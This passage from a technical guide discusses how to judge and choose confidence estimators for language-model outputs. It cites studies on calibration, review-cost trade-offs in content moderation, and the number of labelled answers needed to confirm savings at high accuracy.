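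When a model's accuracy is between 70 and 95%, its untrained confidence scores are more often close to that accuracy. But of two models with the same accuracy, one can be overconfident and the other underconfident, so relying on these scores without labels is still risky. A developer can start with a score that needs only one call, which takes the least compute. Agreement loses its advantage in calibration above about 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues advise combining ten queries below about 85% accuracy and using stated confidence above about 90%, unless finer thresholds are necessary. The evidence for these cutoffs is limited, because they measured how well scores separated "yes" from "no" cases, and the clear gains for weaker models came from one of the three question sets. Above 90%, combining ten sub-questions often made the ranking worse, while combining ten rewordings of the same question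 hardly changed it.

A trained estimator can still help at this level. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model to predict whether a language model's content-moderation decisions were correct. Its inputs were token probabilities, stated confidence and the language model's own reports of unclear cases. On English texts, with accuracy set to about 83%, using this estimator led to a lower cost than using any single token-probability signal for all seven language models. On videos the results were mixed, and for two of nine models using it led to a higher cost than trusting every decision.

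The published savings are too large, however, because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Bachar and colleagues assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. For GPT-4o mini, the best single signal sent 331 decisions to review, which costs as much as 212 missed errors, although the test set contained only 150 errors. The trained estimator sent 148 decisions to review, which costs as much as 95 missed errors. It was clearly better than the single signal, but accepting every decision without review may have cost about the same as using the estimator.

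When accuracy is above 95%, ECE is almost useless for choosing between estimators, because there is little room for overconfidence. It is more useful to compare how many of the errors each estimator places among its lowest scores. This follows mathematically, but there is little direct evidence about which estimator ranks errors lowest. The highest accuracy in the tests by Sun and colleagues was 93%, and the clearest result at higher accuracy comes from one small model on school arithmetic.

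Errors are so rare at this level that even a useful saving is hard to confirm. In the review example, the calibrated score saves 0.15 per answer compared with reviewing everything. With 1,000 labelled answers, that saving has a standard error of about 0.13. The developer would need roughly 3,200 labelled answers for the saving to be twice its standard error.

It takes fewer labels to show that a group of high-confidence answers is safe to trust. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one model made 6 errors in 819 answers with a confidence of at least 0.97. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.3% to 1.6%, well below the 4% at which a review would become worthwhile in the example.
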